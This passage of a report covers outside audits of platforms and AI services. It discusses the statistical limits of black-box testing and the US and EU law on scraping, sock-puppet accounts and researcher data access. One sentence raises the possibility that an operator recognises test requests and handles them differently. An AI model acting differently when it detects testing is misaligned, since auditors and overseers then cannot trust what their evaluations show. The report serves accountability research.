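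A high score in testing may also overstate how well the software works in the audit. In Pecher and colleagues' study, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 correctly identified the stance of 94 per cent of 50 test videos about American politics. With so few videos, the true figure could plausibly be between 84 and 98 per cent. The researchers found the test videos by searching for phrases that expressed a clear view, and they acknowledge that less straightforward videos may be missing.

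That study also used the same GPT-4.1 labels to decide which videos the accounts liked and to measure the feeds. If GPT-4.1 mislabeled a satirical video as sincere support, an account might like it, TikTok might recommend similar videos, and GPT-4.1 would label those as support too. Having people separately check enough videos from each group being compared would help catch such errors.

### From a difference to its cause

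Even an accurate measurement may leave the cause unknown. The simulated Twitter ranked tweets only by predicted likes and retweets, with no rule about politics. Across all users, it still amplified right-wing politicians more than left-wing ones. Far-right MPs' tweets appeared about 70 per cent more often in the ranked feeds than in the newest-first ones. An auditor who saw only the feeds might have suspected a deliberate boost.

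Dividing the users by their politics gave a better explanation. The ranking mostly showed people more tweets from politicians they already agreed with. Far-left users, for example, saw 42 per cent more tweets from Communist MPs and 31 per cent fewer from the centrist governing party. However, they also saw more from some far-right MPs. Those MPs were similarly hostile to elites, which may explain why the model predicted that far-left users would engage with them.

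The simulation shows that a political skew can arise without a political rule, but it can't show that this happened on Twitter, whose ranking used many more signals. Random assignment wouldn't have settled the matter either. It can establish that changing an account changed its feed, but not which part of the system was responsible or what its designers intended.

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. A black-box auditor learns only about the cases they thought to try. They can't test the parts of a system separately, and what they infer about why it produces an output may be wrong. Finding a fault from the outside also gives little guidance on how to fix it.

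Random testing can miss rare faults. If an auditor sends 1,000 randomly chosen requests and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent. At that rate, a service that handles a million requests a day would fail about 3,000 times a day. Access to the model's internals could help an auditor search for such failures instead of relying on chance to find them. An operator might also recognise test requests and handle them differently from ordinary ones.

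Casper and colleagues argue persuasively that a thorough audit requires more than black-box access, especially if a regulator will rely on it to declare a system safe. Outsiders often can't get more than black-box access, but many of their claims don't require more. Outputs are enough to show that a chatbot published sexualised images of real people, or that a reseller's answers differ from those of the model it advertises. Claims that a system has no serious faults, or that its operator biased it on purpose, need other evidence.

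The table compares the five main methods of outside audit on that basis.

| Method | What it can support | Commonest error |
|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts | The platform responds to a particular history, action or stated trait | Assuming that real users would get the same results as new accounts following a script |
| Bulk collection of public output | A kind of content is common or rare in the material collected | Applying the figure to everything users see |
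| Autocomplete records | A suggestion appears, or differs between names, places or search engines | Treating a missing suggestion as proof of censorship |
| Response times | A service probably reuses stored work, or slows down more than another on long prompts | Mistaking delays in the network or queue for a property of the model, or missing a real effect because of them |
| Comparison of a model's answers | A service's answers differ from those of a trusted copy, or from its own earlier answers | Treating any difference as proof of a cheaper model or of deliberate deception |

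## Can an auditor be prosecuted or sued in the United States?

In the United States, an outside auditor is much more likely to be sued than prosecuted, and the risk depends on how the auditor collects data. Anti-hacking law is mainly a risk for methods that use accounts, such as sock puppets. Anyone who has agreed to an operator's terms of service, including every customer of a model API, risks a claim for breach of contract. Copyright law also forbids getting around certain technical barriers, and companies have begun to use that rule against scrapers who never log in.

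### What counts as hacking?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization" or to go beyond the access one has been given. It also lets a company sue, usually only if it has lost at least $5,000. Courts give the Act's wording on access the same meaning in criminal and civil cases, so a dispute between two companies can affect what a prosecutor could charge a researcher with. The Act doesn't define "without authorization". For auditors, the main question has been whether a website can withhold authorization simply by forbidding something in its terms.

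The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was entitled to use, though his department's policy forbade using it for that purpose. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because the test is whether a person may enter that part of the computer at all. It compared this to a gate that is either up or down. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, notes that the Court did not settle what counts as a gate. A password does, but a block aimed at particular software may not.

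A year later the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, considered public web pages in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*. LinkedIn had told hiQ to stop scraping profiles that anyone could see. The court compared the conduct the CFAA forbids to breaking and entering, and reasoned that a page open to everyone probably has no gate to break through. But the court was deciding only whether to protect hiQ while the lawsuit continued, so it did not finally resolve the CFAA claim.

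Pages behind a login are riskier to audit. Power Ventures, a rival social network, used Facebook accounts with their owners' permission. Facebook ordered it to stop, but it continued. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit held that once Facebook had objected, Power needed permission from Facebook as well as from the users.

Suppose a researcher is copying public product pages without logging in, and the operator writes to tell her to stop. Under *hiQ*, she could probably continue without breaking the CFAA. If only account holders could see the pages, the operator would have a much stronger case under *Power Ventures*.

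The law is less clear for a researcher who is logged in but looks only at pages that anyone could open. This issue came up in Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity. According to the ACLU and Knight First Amendment Institute's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), Amazon conceded that the CFAA doesn't apply to public websites, but suggested that it could apply when logged-in customers used Perplexity's software to view public information. The Ninth Circuit decided the appeal on another ground.

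### What *Sandvig v. Barr* did and did not decide

Christian Sandvig, who had warned in a 2014 paper that the CFAA might forbid sock puppets, and other researchers sued the government to find out whether it did. Some of them planned to create fake profiles on housing and job websites to test whether the sites discriminated by race or gender. Their method was similar to the housing tests of the 1970s, but used programs instead of human testers.

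In 2018 a federal trial court in Washington, D.C., allowed part of the case to continue. It called scraping "merely a technological advance that makes information collection easier", much like using a tape recorder instead of taking notes. In 2020, in *Sandvig v. Barr*, the same court held that breaking a consumer website's terms of service is not in itself a crime under the CFAA. The judge warned that otherwise each website could become "its own criminal jurisdiction". Because the researchers' plans were not criminal under this reading, the court dismissed the case as moot.

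*Sandvig* is much narrower than the general permission for audits that researchers sometimes cite it as. The court never ruled on the argument by the researchers in the case that the First Amendment protected their work, because it no longer needed to. It also didn't decide whether an operator could sue for breach of contract over the same fake accounts. Other courts don't have to follow a trial court's decision, though *Van Buren* has since made *Sandvig*'s reading of the CFAA more secure.

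The Justice Department took a similar position in May 2022, when it told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. It added that breaking a website's terms is not enough by itself to justify charges. It gave the example of creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites, which is almost exactly what the *Sandvig* researchers had planned.

The policy makes a federal prosecution over an ordinary sock puppet audit unlikely. But a later administration can withdraw it, and it doesn't prevent private lawsuits or state charges. "Security research" is also narrower than auditing. Testing whether an AI service leaks customers' data fits the term better than measuring whether a video feed favours one political party.

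### Is it the user or the toolmaker who accesses the site?

The most important recent ruling came from Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, which makes a web browser called Comet. The browser includes an AI assistant that can find and buy products on Amazon for a customer who is logged in. Amazon complained that the assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent and broke Amazon's terms of service. Before suing, Amazon sent Perplexity a letter demanding that it stop.

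On 9 March 2026, trial judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents off Amazon's site until the case was decided. She relied on *Power Ventures*, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Amazon had not agreed to let the agents into customers' accounts, even though the customers had.

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit reversed this in *Amazon.com Services v. Perplexity AI*. It held that Amazon was unlikely to win under the CFAA, because the customer accesses Amazon's computers and Perplexity does not. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's view that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary customers criminals for using such tools. They rejected Amazon's claim under California's computer-crime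 law for the same reason.

The court relied on the fact that the assistant operated through a browser on the customer's own machine, so Perplexity's servers did not communicate directly with Amazon's. Perplexity received screenshots and could send the assistant instructions, but the court held that these activities alone did not amount to access.

Many AI agents, by contrast, run on their maker's servers. Wu points out that the judges left open whether a company with more control over its agent might itself count as entering the site. The judges also did not overrule *Power Ventures*. They explained that the earlier court had assumed Power was the one accessing Facebook and had mostly analyzed whether Power was authorized.

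The court stressed that its decision was limited, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." It ruled on a temporary order, using the evidence available at that stage, and sent the case back to the trial court. In a footnote, it added that Amazon can still regulate its customers' access through its terms of service.

### What the Perplexity ruling could mean for audits

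Auditors can only infer how the case applies to them, because it was not about research. It probably most helps projects that rely on volunteers, such as The Markup's Citizen Browser, which gave people a browser that shared what they saw on Facebook and YouTube with researchers. The court's reasoning suggests that when a volunteer logs in on her own computer and the software records her feed, she, not the researchers, is accessing the platform.

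That would have mattered to the Ad Observatory at New York University, which gave Facebook users a browser extension for sharing the political advertisements they saw. Facebook, now Meta, threatened the project with legal action in October 2020 and disabled the researchers' accounts in August 2021. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*, the lawyer Jake Karr calls the ruling a win for independent journalism and research. The institute had argued for that outcome in court, but the inference about volunteers is reasonable.

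A research extension could still face legal trouble because it collects data for someone else's study, whereas Perplexity's assistant was shopping for the customer. Wu proposes that courts ask whose purpose the software serves. Under that test, a company would normally share its user's right to enter a site, but would lose that protection if it used the session for its own purposes.

A platform could then argue that recording a feed is the researcher's errand. The researcher could reply that it is the volunteer's errand too, because the volunteer installed the extension to donate the data. This reply is much stronger if the extension collects only what the volunteer agreed to share. Wu's test is a proposal that no court has to adopt.

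The ruling doesn't protect the volunteers in the same way. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users. The court's footnote suggests that a platform could at least enforce its terms against them, so a researcher who is safe from a lawsuit might still put a volunteer's account at risk.

Researchers who run their own sock puppets gain little from the Perplexity decision, because they both make the tool and use it. In the audit of X by Morosini and colleagues, a language model chose the actions of 1,120 accounts, but the researchers had opened the accounts and set the rules. A court following Perplexity would probably treat the researchers as the people accessing X, and they would then have to show that their access was authorized.

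*Van Buren* and *Sandvig* would help the auditors, because X had issued the accounts and breaching its terms is probably not enough to make using those accounts a crime. If X had sent a letter ordering them to stop and they had continued, *Power Ventures* would considerably weaken their position. The ACLU and Knight First Amendment Institute argue that a letter shouldn't have this effect, because companies could then shut down research they disliked by threatening criminal liability. The Ninth Circuit did not need to address that argument, so the question remains open.

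The Perplexity decision may most clearly benefit people who write audit software. Someone who publishes a scraper or browser extension can now argue that its users, not its author, access the site. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) reports that its lawyers often advise developers who worry about the CFAA merely because they make tools that others use to reach websites.

### When is breaking the terms of service a breach of contract?

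Even if an audit isn't hacking, it may breach a contract. People usually agree to a platform's terms when they open an account, and those terms often forbid scraping or false identities. To win damages, the operator generally has to show that the auditor agreed to the terms, broke them and caused a loss.

hiQ did well on anti-hacking law and then lost on contract. In late 2022 the trial court found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, both by scraping and through contractors who used fake profiles. So a sock puppet can break a contract even when it doesn't break the CFAA.

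An auditor who never logs in may not have agreed to the platform's terms. In January 2024 Meta lost a contract case against Bright Data, which sells scraped data and scraping tools. The judge read Meta's terms as covering people's use of Facebook and Instagram, and held that they did not forbid collecting public pages while logged out. Meta had no evidence that Bright Data had scraped while logged in.

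Several of the audits described earlier collected their data without logging in, including Haroon and colleagues' audit of YouTube with 100,000 sock puppets and The Markup's audit of Amazon searches. Staying logged out limits what the results can show about typical users, but after the Meta case it also looks like useful legal protection. The ruling depended on the wording of Meta's terms, however, so an operator with broader terms might have a stronger case if it could show that a visitor who never opened an account had agreed to them.

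Four months later, another California judge, William Alsup, dismissed X's similar suit against Bright Data. Skadden's *District Court Adopts Broad View* (2024) explains that he applied conflict preemption, a doctrine under which a state-law claim fails if it would interfere with federal law, in this case copyright law. X's users own the copyright in most of what they post, so a ban on copying their posts would give X control over material it doesn't own.

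Alsup also held that X needed to prove harm as well as a breach, according to MediaPost's *Judge Throws Out X's Claims Against Data Scraper*. In his order in *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California), he pointed out that X was selling its own tools for extracting the same kind of public data. That makes it harder to believe that copying the data is harmful in itself.

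These are trial-court decisions from one district in California, and a company has won on a contract claim elsewhere. According to Proskauer, a law firm that has represented Bright Data, a Texas court temporarily barred the travel company Kiwi from scraping Southwest Airlines' site. The court found that Southwest was likely to prove that Kiwi had breached its terms. Kiwi was also selling Southwest's tickets without permission, so the airline could point to a commercial injury that an academic audit seldom causes.

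### X's lawsuit against its critics

The contract case closest to an outside audit is *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*. In February 2023 CCDH, the group that later counted Grok's sexualised images, published a report estimating that ten accounts Twitter had reinstated under Elon Musk would bring the company up to $19 million a year in advertising revenue. CCDH had used a scraping tool to collect 9,615 public tweets for the report.

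X, formerly Twitter, sued CCDH that July. It alleged that at least eight advertisers had paused their spending after reading CCDH's publications, and that it had lost tens of millions of dollars. When CCDH opened a Twitter account in 2019, it agreed to terms that banned scraping without Twitter's consent.

The judge, Charles Breyer, rejected all of X's claims in March 2024. "This case is about punishing the Defendants for their speech," he wrote in *X Corp v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc., et al* (Breyer, 2024). In his view there had been a "technical breach" of the terms, but X's contract claim failed because of the losses it was trying to recover. He did not hold that researchers may ignore a ban on scraping.

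X's main alleged loss was the departure of advertisers, which resulted from what CCDH published rather than from its collection of the tweets. A company seeking compensation for damage to its reputation normally has to sue for defamation and prove that the statements were false, which X had not tried to do. Breyer also reasoned that CCDH could not have foreseen such losses when it accepted the terms in 2019, before Musk bought the company and changed its policies.

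X then asked to add the cost of investigating and responding to the scraping to its claim. Breyer refused, because collecting a few thousand public tweets through Twitter's own search function could not plausibly have damaged its systems. He contrasted this with large-scale commercial scraping that might overload a company's servers. The *New York Times* copied hundreds of thousands of posts to count Grok's images, and an audit of that size would be harder to defend with this argument.

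Goldman, in *Court Says Twitter Misused Litigation to Punish Defendants for Their Speech*, welcomes the outcome but doubts part of the reasoning. Contracts usually remain binding when circumstances change, so he finds it odd to excuse CCDH because it could not have predicted Musk's takeover. He thinks X's real problem was tracing its losses to the scraping. That explanation is more persuasive, and it would protect auditors regardless of when they agreed to the terms. Goldman suspects the decision was a one-off and that a different judge with different facts might not agree.

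CCDH also benefited from California's anti-SLAPP law, which lets courts quickly dismiss lawsuits aimed at speech on public issues and can make the company that sued pay the other side's legal costs. Breyer held that gathering the data was part of CCDH's protected speech. The law doesn't apply to claims under federal laws such as the CFAA, and an auditor sued in another state may have weaker protection or none.

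X's CFAA claim concerned data from Brandwatch, a company that analyses social media, not the scraped tweets. CCDH had obtained this data allegedly by using another organisation's login. Breyer dismissed the claim mainly because X's investigation costs were not the technological harm that counts towards the CFAA's financial threshold. His decision therefore doesn't establish that auditors may use someone else's login.

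X appealed, and the ACLU, EFF and Knight First Amendment Institute asked the Ninth Circuit to go further than Breyer had. In their *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2024), they argued that a ban on scraping is void under California law when a company uses it against journalism or research on matters of public interest. If the court accepted this, auditors would no longer have to rely on the operator's claim for damages being weak.

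The court heard the appeal on 30 September 2026. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that the judges seemed sceptical of X's case. One questioned its claim for damages, and another doubted that the groups X had sued could be liable for publishing true information. Questions at a hearing don't reliably predict the result, and no ruling had been reported by early December.

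By then the lawsuit had lasted more than three years, which is a serious burden for a small organisation even if it wins. In a 2023 survey of 167 academics and researchers, respondents described more than 100 studies of X that had stalled, changed direction or ended. Over half of those interviewed said they feared that X would sue them. X had also restricted access to its data, so the survey can't show how many of the studies would have gone ahead without that fear. But it suggests that a lawsuit can discourage research long before a court decides it.

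### Getting around a technical barrier

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids circumventing a technical measure that controls access to copyrighted work. Breaking the encryption on a DVD is the standard example. Companies now argue that the same rule covers systems that keep scrapers off websites.

This argument could get around two defences that have helped scrapers in contract cases. Section 1201 doesn't require an agreement, so staying logged out isn't a defence. A successful plaintiff can also claim between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention without proving any loss. If a court counted every automated search as a separate act, damages for 10,000 searches would be at least $2 million.

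In December 2025 Google sued SerpApi, which sells data scraped from Google's search results, under this law. Google accused SerpApi of circumventing SearchGuard, a system designed to block automated access to the results. It made separate claims about SerpApi's own conduct and the service SerpApi sold to others.

On 20 July 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed both claims. She ruled that SearchGuard cannot control access to a copyrighted work when a results page contains no copyrighted content. PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* reports that this part of the dismissal is final in her court because amending the complaint could not fix the problem.

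The judge treated pages with copyrighted material differently. Google's information boxes, called Knowledge Panels, sometimes include images that Google has licensed from others. According to Search Engine World's *In a Win for SEO’s and Webmasters, Googles’ SERPAPI “Scraping” Lawsuit Tossed*, she gave Google 21 days to file a new complaint about those pages. The new complaint would have to allege that the owners had authorized SearchGuard to protect their images.

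Reddit had more success in a separate case against SerpApi, most of which survived a motion to dismiss the same month. The complaint concerned Reddit users' posts that appear in Google's search results. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) explains why the court let the circumvention claim continue. The court reasoned that SearchGuard tells people and programs apart, and compared it to a door that uses facial recognition to admit residents but not other visitors. This reasoning addresses the possible defense that nothing is locked because anyone can read a Google results page.

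The court also found it plausible that Reddit had authorized Google to protect the posts. Reddit's users grant it rights over their posts, and Reddit has a partnership agreement with Google. In this court's view, the owner's broad permission for measures that control access is enough, even if the owner did not approve SearchGuard by name.

The two decisions are partly compatible, because Reddit could point to copyrighted posts and a chain of permission, while Google's complaint lacked that chain. Both courts ruled early in the case, when a court asks only whether the alleged facts could support a claim, so neither decided whether SerpApi had broken the law.

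An audit of search results could face the same kind of claim. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 searches to study Google's AI Overviews, and the result pages could have included licensed images and quotations from Reddit. Automating a search is different from defeating a barrier, so the researchers didn't necessarily circumvent anything. But the Reddit decision makes it risky to assume that a page is free to copy because people can read it without a password. SerpApi sells its data, and neither decision settles how the law would treat a non-profit researcher.

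### The main risk for each method

The table applies these cases to outside audit methods. The third column lists rulings, some of them preliminary or from a single trial court, and the fourth lists questions they leave open.

| Method | Main legal risk | What courts have ruled | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scraping public pages or autocomplete suggestions while logged out | A circumvention claim, if the site has a barrier against programs | The CFAA probably doesn't cover public pages (*hiQ*), and Meta's terms did not forbid logged-out scraping | Whether a barrier that admits people but not programs controls access to copyrighted work |
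| Sock puppets with accounts | Breach of contract | Breaking a site's terms is not in itself a crime (*Sandvig*), but fake profiles can breach a contract (the later *hiQ* ruling) | Whether continuing after a demand to stop breaks the CFAA, and what losses an operator can recover |
| Browser tools run by volunteers | Contract claims against the volunteers, or suspension of their accounts | When the tool runs on the user's computer, the user probably accesses the site and the toolmaker doesn't (*Perplexity*) | Whether this covers tools that serve a researcher's purposes or run on a researcher's servers |
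| Timing a model service or comparing its answers | Breach of contract | None of these cases involved a model API | Whether an operator can enforce a term that restricts testing |

Auditors of model services have the least case law to rely on. They normally use their own accounts and send requests that the service is built to answer, so a hacking claim looks weak as long as they don't access other customers' data or use someone else's login. But they can't avoid the service's contract by logging out, because an API generally works only for registered customers.

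X's appeal could therefore matter to them even though it concerns tweets. Suppose an auditor reports that a company is serving a cheaper model than the one it advertises, and customers leave. If the Ninth Circuit agrees with Breyer that a company can't use its terms of service to recover losses caused by a critical report, the auditor would have a strong defence against a claim for that lost business. The company could still close the auditor's account and might recover losses caused by the testing itself.

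## What does the law allow in Europe?

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms and search engines to give researchers data, whereas auditors in the US cases could at best hope to work without interference. This duty applies to services that the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has designated as "very large", which generally means they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

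### Public data and internal data

Article 40 of the DSA offers two routes, which the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) describe.

| | Article 40(12) | Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Publicly accessible on the platform's interface | Internal |
| Who can apply | Researchers with or without an institution | "Vetted" researchers affiliated with a research organisation |
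| Purpose | To study systemic risks in the EU | The same, or to assess what the platform does to reduce those risks |
| Who decides | The platform | The regulator in the EU country where the platform is established |
| In effect since | 2023 | October 2025 |

On both routes, researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and ask only for what they need. Systemic risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health or children.

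The regulator has 80 working days (about four months) to act on an application for internal data, and can take longer if it explains why. Successful applicants may receive the data or may have to analyse it inside a secure system. The platform can ask the regulator to change the request, but its commercial interests don't automatically justify a refusal.

Researchers could use internal data to study things they can't study with fake accounts, such as how a feed differs among real users. But they have to request specific data without knowing what the company holds, a central problem in *The Great Data Standoff*. Platforms are supposed to publish catalogues of their data, but these need not be complete. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is an early user of these data requests. It is investigating whether Google's AI Overviews harm news sites by taking away their clicks, according to *What ChatGPT’s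 DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026).

### Does the law protect scraping and fake accounts?

Article 40(12) doesn't mention scraping, but the Commission addressed it in a December 2025 decision against X. It concluded that a contractual ban on independent access is "in direct contradiction with Art. 40.12" (quoted in Marsh and Seiling, 2026, *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*). The Commission also said that qualified researchers don't have to ask the platform first, because waiting for permission could cause the "undue delay" that the law forbids. If the platform blocks their program, they would have to show that they qualify before continuing.

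This is a much stronger position than scrapers have in the United States, but it is the Commission's interpretation, and EU courts could disagree.

Fake accounts, or sock puppets, are a harder case because they give the platform false information as well as collecting data from it. In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, KInIT researchers argue that Article 40(12) permits them to break a platform's terms in this way when they study systemic risks. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, also think that collecting data through sock puppets can fall within the article. But the passages that Marsh and Seiling quote concern the collection of public data, not false identities. The DSA also leaves "publicly accessible" undefined, so it is unclear whether the term covers a TikTok feed, where every video may be public but the selection is shown to only one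 account. Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra (2025), in *A cross-domain framework for auditing algorithms*, call the legal position of audits that break terms of service uncertain, and that still seems right for sock puppets.

Researchers need independent collection partly because official access can leave out much of what users see. Bekavac and Palmieri used sock puppets to record posts that Instagram and TikTok recommended around the 2024 US and 2025 German elections, then looked for the same posts in the companies' research APIs. Instagram's minimum follower count alone excluded 49.35 per cent of the posts. Between 17.7 and 23.3 per cent of the TikTok posts became unavailable within weeks, and the rate was roughly twice as high for political posts. TikTok's API supplied only 32 of the 186 data fields that its website sends to a browser. The fields missing from the two platforms' APIs included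 labels showing how the platforms had moderated a post or reduced its reach, which an auditor of the ranking would especially want.

### Enforcement against X, Meta and TikTok

The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, €40 million of it for failing to give researchers adequate access. For five months after Article 40(12) took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7 per cent of applications. It rejected researchers outside the EU, although the article requires only that the research help people understand risks in the EU. It steered rejected applicants towards an API that cost at least $5,000 a month. Bekavac and Palmieri reasonably conclude that data X sells to any paying customer can't be too confidential for researchers.

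In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to correct these failures (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). X promised free access, faster decisions and new terms that don't forbid eligible researchers to scrape public data. It has six months, until January 2027, to carry out the plan. The Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, had judged the plan insufficient, particularly the arrangements for auditing it. The Commission then clarified several points that X must follow. X could keep its promise about scraping and still use technical measures to block scrapers.

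Other cases are less advanced. In June 2025 the Commission made commitments by the shopping site AliExpress binding. Some of them concern researchers' access to public data. In October 2025 it reached preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had also failed to give researchers adequate access. A company can respond to preliminary findings or offer commitments before the Commission makes a final decision.

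Meta has since made commitments on how users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions. *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, published by the European Commission on 30 November 2026, doesn't mention researcher access, so that part of the case appears to remain open. The Commission also reached a preliminary finding against TikTok in November, but it concerns the "rabbit hole" effect of the For You feed, not data access.

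### Suing for access in Germany

Researchers can sometimes go to court themselves instead of waiting for the Commission. Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a non-profit organisation in Berlin, has sued twice for access to X's public data. In the first case, about online debate during German elections, it won a temporary order in 2025 but lost it after a hearing. Heise's *Data access for researchers* reports that the court accepted DRI's right to rely on the DSA but found the case not urgent enough for a temporary order, because DRI had waited too long to sue.

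For its next project, on Hungary's election of 12 April 2026, DRI set X strict deadlines and sued as soon as X refused. A lower court ruled that it had no jurisdiction. On 17 February a Berlin appeals court reversed that decision and ordered X to provide access, without quotas, until 30 June. Reuters' *German court orders X to grant data access for Hungary election research* (2026) reports that the order took effect immediately. Even so, DRI had less than eight weeks until the vote.

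EU rules normally require claimants to sue a company where it is based, which for X is Ireland. The appeals court treated the refusal of data as a tort, a civil wrong for which a claimant can sue elsewhere. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026) write in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* that the ruling matters because few research projects could afford a lawsuit in Ireland. They work for DRI and for a group that supported its case. They acknowledge that other German courts don't have to follow the ruling.

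The court also rejected X's argument that organisations can't count as researchers. It held that Article 40(12) gives researchers a right they can enforce themselves. A temporary order is most useful for research tied to a fixed date, such as that of an election. Researchers studying a feed over several years would find it harder to show that their case can't wait for an ordinary lawsuit.

### Testing whether TikTok protects minors from targeted advertising

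An outside audit can also test whether a platform obeys the DSA. Article 28(2) forbids platforms to show minors advertisements based on profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to infer traits such as a person's interests. In December 2025, KInIT tested TikTok's compliance with four pairs of sock puppets, all using German internet connections. The two accounts in each pair had the same gender and interest, but one had a stated age of 16 or 17 and the other 20 or 21. Each account first searched for videos on its topic, then spent an hour a day on the For You feed for ten days, watching, liking and bookmarking videos that matched its interest and skipping the rest.

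After excluding the pair interested in politics, the researchers had 7,095 videos and classified 1,346 of them as advertising. They distinguished formal advertisements, which advertisers pay TikTok to show, from commercial posts by influencers and brands. Some of those posts carried a label such as "paid partnership", but most did not.

| | Minors | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Formal advertisements | 28 | 515 |
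| Share matching the account's interest | 14.3% | 21.2% |
| Other commercial posts | 237 | 566 |
| Share matching the account's interest | 91.6% | 79.5% |

Some advertisements would match an account's interest by chance. The researchers therefore subtracted the share of advertisements on the same topic shown to accounts of the same age with other interests. For example, 91.89 per cent of the commercial posts shown to the minor interested in beauty were about beauty, compared with 5.62 per cent for the other minors. They call the difference, 86.27 percentage points, the profiling effect. For the three minors it ranged from 84 to 93 points.

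The researchers conclude that TikTok complies with Article 28(2), because they found no consistent profiling in the formal advertisements shown to minors. This is weak evidence, because there were so few of those advertisements. The minor interested in fitness received none. Three of the seven shown to the minor interested in gaming were about gaming, compared with two of the 21 shown to the other minors. The paper reports that difference as statistically significant, but under an exact test, which suits such small numbers better, chance would produce a difference this large about 8 per cent of the time. The evidence that minors received far fewer formal advertisements than adults is stronger for the fitness and gaming pairs, but in the beauty pair the minor received 21 and the adult six.

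The audit's main claim is that the DSA defines advertising too narrowly. Under Article 3(r), something is an advertisement only if the platform is paid to promote it, so the ban on profiling doesn't apply when a cosmetics company pays an influencer and TikTok recommends the video for free. Other EU laws forbid hidden advertising, but the researchers say none specifically bars platforms from using profiling to decide which minors see it. They propose defining advertising by its commercial purpose and extending the ban to everything that fits that definition.

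The gap follows from the wording of the law, and the audit shows that it could matter in practice. But the audit doesn't show that TikTok singles out minors for commercial posts. The accounts had liked every video they identified as on their topic, so an account assigned to beauty would get a feed full of beauty videos, which would naturally include promotions for beauty products. The adults' commercial posts were also strongly matched to their interests, with profiling effects of 60 to 87 points. The paper's headline finding, that profiling was five to eight times stronger, compares minors' commercial posts with adults' formal advertisements, which are a different kind of content. The researchers also couldn't check whether anyone had paid for the posts they classified as commercial.

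### What does data protection law require?

Researchers who have a right to collect data must still comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which protects information about identifiable people even when they have posted it publicly. Researchers need a legal basis to scrape such information. A public university can often rely on its public task, while a campaign group might rely on a legitimate interest, which it must weigh against the interests of the people concerned.

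Researchers must also collect no more data than the study requires, keep it secure, and remove or replace names where the study can do without them. Normally they have to tell people that they hold data about them. If contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, they can protect people in other ways, such as publishing a notice. The rules are stricter for information about health, political opinions or sexual orientation, which audits of political or medical content can easily pick up.

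Verfassungsblog (2025), a legal commentary site, gives the example of a researcher scraping a Facebook group for cancer patients to study healthcare fraud. The researcher might need the posts but could discard the details that identify patients. In the Hungarian case, X objected to DRI's safeguards without saying what was wrong with them. The Berlin court was satisfied with the safeguards because DRI had explained how it would secure the data and limit access to authorised staff.

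Sock puppets reduce the problem because the viewer whose feed the researcher records isn't a real person, but the feed still contains videos made by real people. With data donation, a volunteer can agree to share her own feed but can't consent on behalf of friends whose posts appear in it.

### Are chatbots and model APIs covered?

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. ChatGPT has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the announcement, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Researchers will then be able to use both routes under Article 40.

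The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Most people use ChatGPT mainly to chat, often without searching the web, and it is unclear how far the new duties extend to those conversations. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function may be a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. Even if they are right, Article 40(12) doesn't fit chatbots well. Anyone can find a post on X, but a chatbot produces an answer only when asked, and usually only the person who asked sees it. Researchers may therefore get more from internal data, such as figures on which sources ChatGPT cites.

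Grok's public replies and Google's AI Overviews are easier to classify, because the replies are posts on X, a designated platform, and the overviews are part of Google's designated search engine. A model API sold to software developers is probably not covered, since its customers aren't using a designated platform or search engine. The DSA is therefore little help to someone testing whether a company has quietly replaced a model.

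The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, partly fills this gap. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models. They also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators for testing the models or publishing the results. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service or misuse users' data, and must follow the company's procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

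These promises are narrower than a general safe harbor for auditors. The code is voluntary, and its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models and the severe risks they might pose. Evaluators also have to apply to the company for access. An auditor who buys an ordinary API account to check for model substitution would have no clear claim to this protection.

### The United Kingdom

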